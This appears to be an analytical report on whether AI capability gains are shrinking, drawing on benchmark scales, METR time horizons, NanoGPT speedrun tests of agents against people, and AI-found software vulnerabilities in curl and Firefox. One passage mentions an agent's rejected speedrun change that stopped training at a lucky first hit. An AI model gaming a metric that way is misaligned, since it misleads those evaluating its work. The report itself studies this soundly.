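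Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while the length of a task has no maximum. Fogelson and colleagues asked whether models trained on a small fixed budget will catch up with the most expensive ones. They prove that the gap eventually closes on any score with a maximum, as long as better hardware and algorithms keep helping both groups. The gap usually lasts on a score without a maximum. So a researcher can determine the answer, perhaps without noticing, by choosing the score.

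If a test has a maximum score of 100 and each generation of models scores at least as high as the last, the gains can add up to no more than 100, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. We can therefore learn little about the models from shrinking gains on such a test.

Ord argues that even if everyone agreed on which of two AI systems was more capable, there would be no agreed way to say by how much. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning. On that measure, chess programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions fit the same games, and progress can speed up on one reasonable scale while it slows down on another.

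Fogelson and colleagues report that a common factor extracted from many benchmarks rises in step with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. They take this as a sign that a logarithmic scale is the right one for capability. But a scale that makes a trend simple may not reflect what the gains are worth, and it can also hide rising costs. They estimate that halving a model's error rate through more training alone takes about 90 times as much computing power, so equal steps between generations could come with steeply falling returns per dollar.

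Changing the scale cannot reverse the order of two models or turn no improvement into some improvement. Some units also have meaning outside the test, such as the dollar value of the human work that agents replace. If each generation's gain in that value were $50,000 smaller than the previous generation's gain, then gains measured in dollars would definitely be shrinking, whatever anyone thought about capability in general.

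### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely used general scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty.

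This assumption determines the size of the steps. On the standard version of the curve, a model that goes from 50% to 73% on a benchmark has gained as much capability as one that goes from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. That may be sensible, since the last few questions are often the hardest, but it is a choice rather than an observation. The scale is also set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

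On this scale the steps have not shrunk. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning had improved by six points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. The best description was a straight line for models without reasoning and a second line, two to three times as steep, for models with reasoning. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed steady progress without acceleration. It gives models five attempts at a machine-learning problem and no outside tools.

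Most of the eight curves could only stay straight or bend upwards, so the comparison was better suited to finding an acceleration than a slowdown. But the pair of lines that won the comparison could have shown a slowdown, and it showed an acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

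Individual releases give a much less reliable picture. OpenAI's "Pro" models rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 155.1 in December, 158.6 in March 2026 and 161.7 in April, according to Epoch AI. The steps of 4.8, 3.5 and 3.2 points are weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The 90% confidence interval for the last model runs from 159.0 to 164.9. The releases also came only seven to 12 weeks apart, and if OpenAI had skipped the one in March, the last step would have been the largest. The series gained 11 points in six and a half months, faster than the general trend.

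The summer of 2025 would have been more misleading. Between mid-April and early August, the record rose by less than half a point, while the trend implied a rise of about four. Strong models such as Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 came out but didn't beat the record. GPT-5 then raised it to 150.0 in August, and by mid-December it had reached 155.1, more than seven points above its level just before GPT-5, about four months earlier. From June 2025 to June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a score of 162.5, the record rose by 15 points, close to the trend.

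Equal steps on the index could also differ in value. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point were worth about 15% more research effort. A rough calculation from the previous two years suggested that it was worth less. They had almost no direct evidence, because studies of how much AI helps researchers seldom report results in a usable form. But they think the value of a given improvement is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, a somewhat smaller step on the index might still help users more than the step before it.

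### Time horizons and the case for a plateau

METR's time horizons have doubled every six to seven months over the long run. METR reports that they grew about sixfold in the nine months after it introduced the measure in March 2025, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months. On a chart in hours, each step is much larger than the one before. Epoch AI plots the logarithm instead, and the same data then look much like Epoch's own index, with a straight line that gets steeper when reasoning models arrive.

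The figures for individual models are too imprecise to compare one step with the next. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend far more trustworthy than any single value. But the slope could also be wrong, as Cunningham told him, because most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

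Choices in the analysis can also make the latest steps look smaller or larger. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. The most recent measured gains therefore shrank, although the models had not changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data in other ways and finds a statistical model that predicts task success better overall than the standard method.

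*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most direct argument that the steps have begun to shrink. It fits an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Growth on such a curve speeds up until an inflection point and then slows down. The fit puts that point at June 6, 2025, so the gains in hours would have been getting smaller since then. The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential.

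That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in units of time, which gave the most weight to the few models with the longest horizons. METR, however, had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where a miss by a factor of two counts the same for any model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable. METR separately objects to S-curves because their early part looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

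The fit also implies a testable ceiling. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, the ceiling cannot be much above four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released within a week of the last model in the data, was already slightly higher, but its confidence interval is too wide to show that the ceiling was exceeded. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR would not have needed this warning if horizons had levelled off at four or five hours.

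Ge and colleagues have a second model that allows for a later plateau. They treat basic language ability and reasoning as separate technologies, each with its own S-curve, whose effects multiply. In this model, reasoning became the main source of growth as basic ability levelled off, so the two together looked like one exponential. The inflection point for basic ability falls in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on June 6, 2026, after which growth should slow without another breakthrough. They present this as a plausible alternative to METR's trend, not as a forecast, and say continued exponential growth is also plausible.

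METR's published time horizons do not yet extend late enough to test this second model. METR last added a model to its page, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on May 8, 2026, about a month before the predicted turning point for reasoning.

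## What happens when agents and people get larger budgets

A time horizon is a single number for each model, measured at whatever budget METR considers generous, so it can't show whether agents start ahead of people and then fall behind. Testing that requires giving both the same problems and recording their scores as the budget grows. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) did this with seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip (GPU).

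Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Both the experts and the agents got a starting solution, a way to score their progress, and a machine with one to six H100s, Nvidia GPUs used to train AI models. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the agents.

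Nobody worked for 32 hours, though. That figure takes the best result from several experts who worked separately, so it partly reflects how much experts differ. Taking the best of four people's results raises the score when those results vary, even if none of the four would have improved after the eighth hour. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depended even more on variety. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but they submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found an excellent one. On one task, both models wrote faster code than any of the nine experts who tried it.

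The budgets were also measured in hours. Agents cost much less per hour than experts, so a comparison in dollars would probably have shown experts overtaking agents later.

The experts' lead on these tasks did not last. Intology (2025) announced in November that Locus, its automated research system, had beaten the human experts on RE-Bench by working over several days with the same resources. Locus combines a model with a harness designed for long experiments, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from better models. It does show that even if people overtake one year's agents at larger budgets, they may not overtake the next year's.

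### Where agents' returns flatten

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord finds the same flattening in a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the length of task that several models could complete against the cost of running them. Ord points out that the agents' curves rise and then level off, while the human line keeps climbing. The human line climbs by definition, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The chart is evidence that agents get diminishing returns, but it can't show that people avoid them.

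Ord divides the cost of each task by the hours a person would need for it. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour, roughly an engineer's wage, on tasks that take two hours. The two-hour tasks are less than three times as long, but each cost about 25 times as much in total. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour at its limit, where it still failed half the time.

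Ord suspected that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were several times too high. Correcting them would lower the models' costs relative to human wages, but would not change how steeply those costs rise. A bigger problem is that some models submitted their answers only at the last moment, so they may have been making progress while their curves looked flat.

Newer agents' scores also levelled off on a problem from a two-week programming contest held in 2022, before modern coding agents could help contestants. The problem was a geometric puzzle with no known best solution, so a better program could always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five 24-hour runs. They improved quickly in the first few hours and had almost stopped improving by the end, although each run could use up to 100 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The best contestants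 started more slowly, kept improving for days and finished far ahead.

If every attempt is an independent draw, a competitor with twice as many attempts as a rival will beat the rival's best score two times out of three, whatever the task. By the end of the day, the agents were gaining less than this from each doubling of effort, so they would have done better to start afresh than to carry on. The human contestants gained more, which suggests that they were learning from their earlier attempts.

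The contest somewhat exaggerates the human advantage. The human curves track the top ten and top 50 people in the final standings, and choosing people by their final scores favours those who improved late. The agents also stopped after one day, so their results over the full two weeks are unknown.

### Pricing agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun as a test and counted spending by both agents and people in dollars, including the cost of the agents' experiments. The record time on eight H100s had fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

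METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors', so METR scaled them up by 58% to match, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost roughly $2,500.

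The true figure is probably higher, because one of the two contributors also reported about 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over the year, which METR left out. METR estimates that all contributors together have spent only 1,650 hours on the speedrun since it began.

Six models then had one run each, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 GPUs and spend up to about $10,000 over five days. Training times and results vary by chance between training runs, so METR repeated every apparent improvement at least 40 times afterwards.

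GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains were noise and disappeared in the repeats, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 sped it up by about 1.5% and had the longest horizon, $3,300. At METR's human rate, a 1.5% improvement takes about 24 hours, or three working days.

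The agents used their GPUs wastefully, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A better harness could reduce that cost, but METR doubts that it would change the horizon much. People would need about $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's whole gain, so even if the agent had made that gain at no cost, its horizon would have been only a few hundred dollars longer.

The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work. If 1% costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, slightly behind GPT-5.5's $160. If 1% costs $10,000, the horizons are $14,400 for Opus 4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5. METR explains that when the two curves have similar slopes, a small change in either can move their crossing a long way. The 1.5% speedup is more reliable than the $3,300 horizon because it does not depend on anyone's memory of how long the work took.

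METR also had trouble choosing a starting state. In earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, the agents had an unfair advantage because they could recall what people had done next. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". The models showed no knowledge of records after March 2026, but by then other agents had already contributed to the code, and a later start leaves fewer easy improvements to find.

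The results fit the claim that reach rises between generations, since two older models found nothing real and newer ones did. They provide little evidence of how much it rises each time, because each model was run only once, and a single run could easily put two similar models in the wrong order. The newer agents had not clearly reached a limit, since each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain into the thousands of dollars.

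### Whether agents' improvements are shallower

The speedrun's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, reviewed those that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found. METR estimates that the maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. That leaves gains of about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which people could match for about $2,250 and $1,250.

One of the rejected changes stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target, which could happen by luck. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that loads training data. GPT-5.5 found this opportunity by examining how long each step took, much as a human engineer might. But the maintainer described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they wouldn't help much with other models.

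This sounds like the low-hanging fruit of the apple-picking model, but people pick a lot of it too. METR classified the speedrun's first 77 records by how obvious each idea was and where it came from. "Shallow" records included upgrades to a standard library and changes to a single setting. "Deep" records introduced a new idea or borrowed one from another field with no obvious connection. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about two-thirds of the records' combined 31-fold speedup in training.

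Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, always alongside a person. All four were shallow or moderate, and none contained an idea invented for the speedrun. But only a third of all records since January 2025 had such an idea. Four records picked at random from that period would have none about one time in five, so the lack of one in the agents' four records could easily be chance.

It is also unclear what can be concluded from those four records about agents working alone, because they don't show how closely people directed the agents, how much computing the agents used, or how many attempts failed first. One of the agents, Station, discovered that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had overlooked for months. Fixing a setting is a shallow change on METR's scale, but the bug was not necessarily easy to find.

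### Later models on the speedrun

Automated systems have since gone further than the agents METR tested. In June 2026, a system from Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026). This 3% gain is twice what Opus 4.8 achieved in METR's test. Matching it would cost people about $7,400 at METR's rate, but we can't tell which side of the crossing it falls on without knowing how much Recursive spent.

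Most of the evidence on newer models comes from another branch of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants there can change the training method and its settings but not the model or the data. The AI company Prime Intellect gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 two weeks on this branch in the spring (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 set a record of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

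The agents relied on people for ideas. They combined and tuned methods they found in other contestants' public entries. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the starting point. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to restart them or steer them away from a method.

People soon retook the lead. By August the best human entry was down to 2,600 steps, although the contestants may have had help from AI. That month, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a tuned but ordinary method that needed 3,290 steps, 690 more than the human record.

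| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap in the first day and doubled that over the following week. Progress still slowed, since the second half of the gain took more than seven times as long as the first, but an evaluator who stopped after 24 hours would have missed that second half.

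The table cannot show how much each generation improved on the last. Prime Intellect ran most models at least three times, kept the best run after a day and continued it if it looked promising, so the runs vary in length. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which ran for about the same time and finished 98 steps apart.

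Fable 5's 82% also should not be compared with the 1.5% speedup in METR's test. METR started its agents at the current record, so any improvement they found would be new. Prime Intellect started its agents at a point from which people had already made large improvements. Both groups tested GPT-5.5, and its results depended heavily on the conditions. It got down to 2,950 steps in the spring, when it had public entries to read and thousands of GPU-hours, but only to 3,234 in August, when it had no internet and eight GPUs for about a day.

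The models mostly found the same ideas, all similar to published ones. This lack of novelty surprised Prime Intellect, which could not say whether the speedrun or the models were responsible. The better models were more careful experimenters. They repeated borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed, while weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, even when their own programming error had caused the failure. Fable 5 gained 31 steps from a late retest of an idea that had failed earlier. In the apple-picking model, an improvement can evidently be high on the tree because it is hard to tell from noise, even if it requires no new idea.

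According to Prime Intellect, Intology's own test, NanoGPT-Bench, produced a much less favorable result. Intology gave agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s, again without internet access, and found that they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. But five months of work by a community is a far larger budget than 2.7 days of computing, and without knowing what each cost, we can't tell whether the agents were worse value for money than people.

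### What newer models gain from larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined budgets across several model generations and kinds of work. It did not test people, so its results don't show where the performance of agents and people crosses. The main experiment compared three successive Claude models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The paper also included earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, one of them a simulated network.

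All the models in the main experiment used the same simple harness, which let them submit many answers to a problem and summarized their earlier work when it grew too long. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without.

Larger budgets helped a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, going from one million tokens to ten million raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to five million added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, more than 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing. Scores on two programming benchmarks also rose little, but their usual budgets were already large, and one budget grew only from 7.3 million tokens to ten million.

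The researchers then split the improvement between generations into three parts. Reach was the share of tasks a model solved in at least two of five attempts. Efficiency was the number of tokens it needed for the tasks it could solve, and reliability was how often it solved them. The researchers could do this for six of the seven benchmarks. Newer models had greater reach on all six, were more reliable on five, and used fewer tokens on four.

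On FrontierMath, GPT-5 and Opus 4 levelled off within the budgets tested, while most of the later models were still improving at the largest budget. This is good evidence that reach rises between generations, because an older model with enough money would have caught up if newer models had only become cheaper. The gains in reach were also concentrated on the harder tasks in FrontierMath, the programming benchmark TerminalBench and one of the cybersecurity tests.

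Reach in this sense differs slightly from the λ of the apple-picking model, which is a limit that no amount of spending can overcome. Suppose an older model solves a task in 10% of attempts and a newer one in 40%. The older model has an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts, while the newer one has a 66% chance. The task would probably count as new reach for the newer model, although the older one could also solve it if someone paid for enough attempts. Some of the measured gain in reach may therefore be a gain in reliability.

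The results also can't show whether the gains are shrinking with each generation. Three models from each company allow only two gains to be compared, and the researchers estimated a single average effect of generation on each benchmark, which would be positive whether the second gain was larger or smaller than the first. They also judged a task's difficulty by how often these same models solved it, so they had no independent measure of difficulty for comparing the gains. On FrontierMath, where the effect was largest, they used only 12 problems, so solving one more would raise a model's score by about eight percentage points.

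Newer models also make better use of a single long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth of it each. The advantage of ten attempts shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. But Opus 4.6 would have gained more from starting again on the two-week contest problem, so how well a model uses ten million tokens evidently depends on the kind of problem.

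### Public records of optimization

If agents can now make real improvements to algorithms, these should eventually show up in the world's records. In August 2026, METR checked seven long-running series for a change of pace around the start of 2026 and found no clear acceleration.

Three of the seven could hardly have shown a change. Entries for the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a large piece of Wikipedia, cannot use GPUs, and the record has not changed since October 2023. The best proven bound on the time needed to multiply very large matrices last improved in 2024. The figures for Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, come out once a year and end in 2025.

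The other four are more informative. Stockfish, a free chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and only one accepted change is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. New solutions to a standard library of optimization problems came fastest in late 2019 and early 2020. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

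The NanoGPT speedrun is harder to interpret. METR counted five contributions credited to AI by August, a fairly small share of the total progress. The record barely moved from January to August 2025, then began to fall regularly. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that it fell by a fifth within three months that year, through changes that mostly saved between half a second and four seconds each. METR thinks contestants could conceivably have been using AI without mentioning it, in which case nobody can tell how much of the acceleration came from AI.

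METR found the overall result puzzling, because TTT-Discover had beaten the record on every optimization problem its developers tried, at trivial cost. METR suggests four reasons why discovery might have sped up in some fields and not in others. People may have spent far more on AI in those fields, as Anthropic did when it pledged up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. AI may be better suited to some problems, or companies may have trained it more on them. Poor data can also hide a change in pace, and companies may keep their discoveries secret.

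Some evidence suggests that AI companies are keeping progress secret, or at least making progress that public contests would miss. OpenAI announced that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had made its models more than 15% more efficient at generating text, a gain that would not appear in any of the seven series. Anthropic limits how much Fable 5 will help customers develop leading language models, so its own researchers may be able to do more with the model than outsiders can.

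A large improvement to one part of a system can also have little effect on the whole. AlphaEvolve sped up one step in training Gemini by 23%, but this reduced the total training time by only 1%.

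## Software vulnerabilities: do new models keep finding more in the same code?

METR's August 2026 review found the sharpest acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to steal data or take over a computer. Widely used programs are a natural test of the apple-picking model, because successive AI models search the same code, like robots searching the same tree one after another. A model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody has found yet. A program's maintainers, not the company that built the model, usually decide whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is.

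If returns diminish within a generation, a model that searches the same code repeatedly should find fewer flaws each time and eventually none. If reach increases between generations, the next model should find flaws that its predecessor kept missing, perhaps including new kinds. If those increases are shrinking, each new model should find fewer new flaws than the one before, or less serious ones.

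Maintainers fix the vulnerabilities each model finds, so a later model searches code with fewer vulnerabilities and may find fewer than its predecessor even if it is better at finding them.

### The rise in reported flaws

In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR counted CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It covered the data-transfer program curl, the encryption library OpenSSL, the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. METR counted a flaw as found by AI if it was publicly credited to an AI system or an AI security company.

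| Software | CVEs in all of 2025 | CVEs in 2026, up to the date shown | AI-marked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 18 to 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 26 |

At these rates, curl would end the year with about eight times its 2025 total, OpenSSL with 11 times and Firefox with nearly three times. Part of the rise must come from people spending more on the search, whichever model they use.

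The pace of discovery at curl has not slowed since June. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), the blog of curl's founder and lead developer, lists nine more flaws fixed in the September release and 22 due for the October 14 release. In his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), Stenberg wrote that the team had already confirmed another 13, which brings the year's total to about 80.

The Firefox figures understate the number of bugs found. Mozilla, which makes the browser, groups many internally discovered bugs under a single CVE, and three of the CVEs for Firefox 150 together covered 316 bugs. In April alone Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, more than METR's count of CVEs for the first seven months of the year. Grouping bugs this way also helps explain why so few Firefox entries carry an AI mark.

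The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly. METR quotes figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks these exploited flaws, showing that new CVEs rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while known exploited flaws rose by 10%. The extra finds may be less useful to attackers than older ones. But attackers often take months or years to use a flaw after its disclosure, and they may never use one that users have already patched, so the slow rise could also mean that defenders patched the flaws first.

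### How serious the new finds are

The curl project rates each flaw as low, medium, high or critical. METR found that 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws in 2026 were rated low, compared with 10 of the other 21. If the AI mark were unrelated to severity, a gap this large in the same direction would occur about one time in 20.

METR marked 14 of the 15 because the finder worked for an AI security company, but many of the other finders probably used AI too, so the comparison isn't really between AI and people. Stenberg wrote in December 2025 that AI tools had found all three flaws then awaiting publication, and by the following May he was reporting that independent researchers were using AI extensively. A company that scans a whole program automatically may simply report more minor flaws than a researcher who uses the same model to check one suspected flaw.

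The increase at curl included more serious flaws as well as minor ones. The number rated above low rose from two of nine in 2025 to 14 of 36 in the first half of 2026. The October release fixed a flaw rated high, and the project had published only two others at that level since 2021.

### Successive Claude models on Firefox

Mozilla has published the closest thing to a record of how successive models performed on one program, Firefox. Its engineers had tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on risky parts of the code, but false alarms made large-scale use impractical (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). In February 2026 they began scanning nearly 6,000 files with Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive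 bugs in Firefox 148, and Claude Mythos Preview found 271 two releases later.

The later model found 12 times as many bugs as the earlier one, even though the earlier one had searched first and left fewer to find. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Something as ordinary as visiting a web page could trigger a high-rated bug, but that bug alone may not let an attacker take over the browser, because Firefox has several layers of defence.

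However, Mozilla's tools changed along with the model. After fixing a first batch of bugs reported by Anthropic, Mozilla built its own harness, which lets a model write and run tests to check suspected bugs. Mozilla attributes the improvement to both better models and better harnesses. It ran several models in the same harness, which could have given a fair comparison, but it published only a rough breakdown of April's fixes. Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 of them and the other models in that harness for about 37. Without knowing how long each model ran, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model.

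Some of the bugs had survived for 15 or 20 years in code that both people and automated tools had examined. Yet Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. A bug's age is therefore an imperfect measure of its height, or how hard it is to find, because experts may have searched for it and failed, or nobody may have looked in that part of the code.

Mozilla's logs also showed the models repeatedly trying and failing to exploit one type of weakness, because an earlier redesign had eliminated it from the browser. More capable models could not have exploited it either.

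Models continued to find serious flaws after April. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published in October, describes critical vulnerabilities that an unreleased model had found over the previous few months in leading browsers and operating systems. This is strong evidence that newer models can still find more than trivial flaws. It doesn't show whether the gain over Mythos Preview was larger or smaller than Mythos Preview's gain over its predecessor, because nobody ran the same search with Mythos Preview.

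### curl after a year of AI scans

Mythos did far worse on curl. On May 6, Stenberg received its analysis of about 178,000 lines of code (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, which they rated low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug, meaning an error that attackers can't use. The analysis also described about 20 other ordinary bugs, nearly all of them real.

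Other AI tools had already examined the code in the previous eight to ten months and prompted between 200 and 300 fixes, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than those tools, and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing". But he also observed that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find, and that new bugs were slowly getting harder to find. He had not seen any AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability.

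The apple-picking model predicts more finds in code that has been searched less thoroughly. Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and CyberScoop reported that it flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Reviewers at Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 that Mythos had rated high or critical. They confirmed over 90% as real and agreed with the high or critical rating for over 62%. Most of these projects had presumably received less scrutiny than curl, though the reviewers may also have been more lenient than curl's maintainers.

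Curl had more flaws than those on the short list from May. By May 26, the team had confirmed 12 for the next release, a record for the project (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). The final number was 18, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl (AISLE, 2026). The Mythos scan found one of the 18, and AISLE, a company that searches code with AI, found six.

A similar case began on 24 August, when Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's tool, Codex Security, also listed no findings. AISLE's own system then produced 29 reports within a day. Within days, curl's maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities, all rated low (Fort, 2026, in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Stanislav Fort works for AISLE, which sells such searches. But Stenberg had published the other tools' results before AISLE began, and his team decided which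 reports counted as vulnerabilities, so AISLE could not have chosen a flattering comparison afterwards.

AISLE continued to find flaws after the September release. Its press release *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs* (2026) claims credit for three-quarters of the vulnerabilities in the October release, which followed Stenberg's request for a comprehensive review.

These results support the claim that returns fade within a single setup, since Mythos went from a short list of flaws to an empty one. They also give reason to doubt that an empty list marks the limit of what a model can find. Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE found its flaws by using a different harness rather than a newer generation of model. Mythos might have found some of the same flaws if it had been run differently. λ therefore depends on both the model and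 its harness, and an empty list can result from a poor search.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three described no bug, and the last recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability.

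The five are hard to place in a series because, as far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic doesn't officially say which model the service uses. The project had also raised its bar for a low rating, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. But he noted that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever hit, and he was considering whether to leave the programme if the finds stayed so trivial. At least on curl, many of the extra finds seem to be worth little.

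### Old flaws and new ones

Some of these searches are clearing a backlog of flaws that built up over decades, while others catch recent mistakes. The two kinds of search can produce very different counts over time, even with the same model.

Suppose a program contains 300 old flaws and its developers add three more each month. If AI tools find a fifth of the flaws present each month, they find 60 in the first month, 49 in the second and 39 in the third. Eventually they find only three a month, because that is how many the developers add. A better model that finds two-fifths of the flaws each month would produce another burst, but the monthly count would then settle at three again.

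In the long run, the number of vulnerabilities found depends on how often developers make new mistakes that the tools can detect. A fall in that number would not mean that new models had stopped improving. An evaluator who compared two models after the existing vulnerabilities were gone might find no difference, although one model could have found them all in half the time the other needed.

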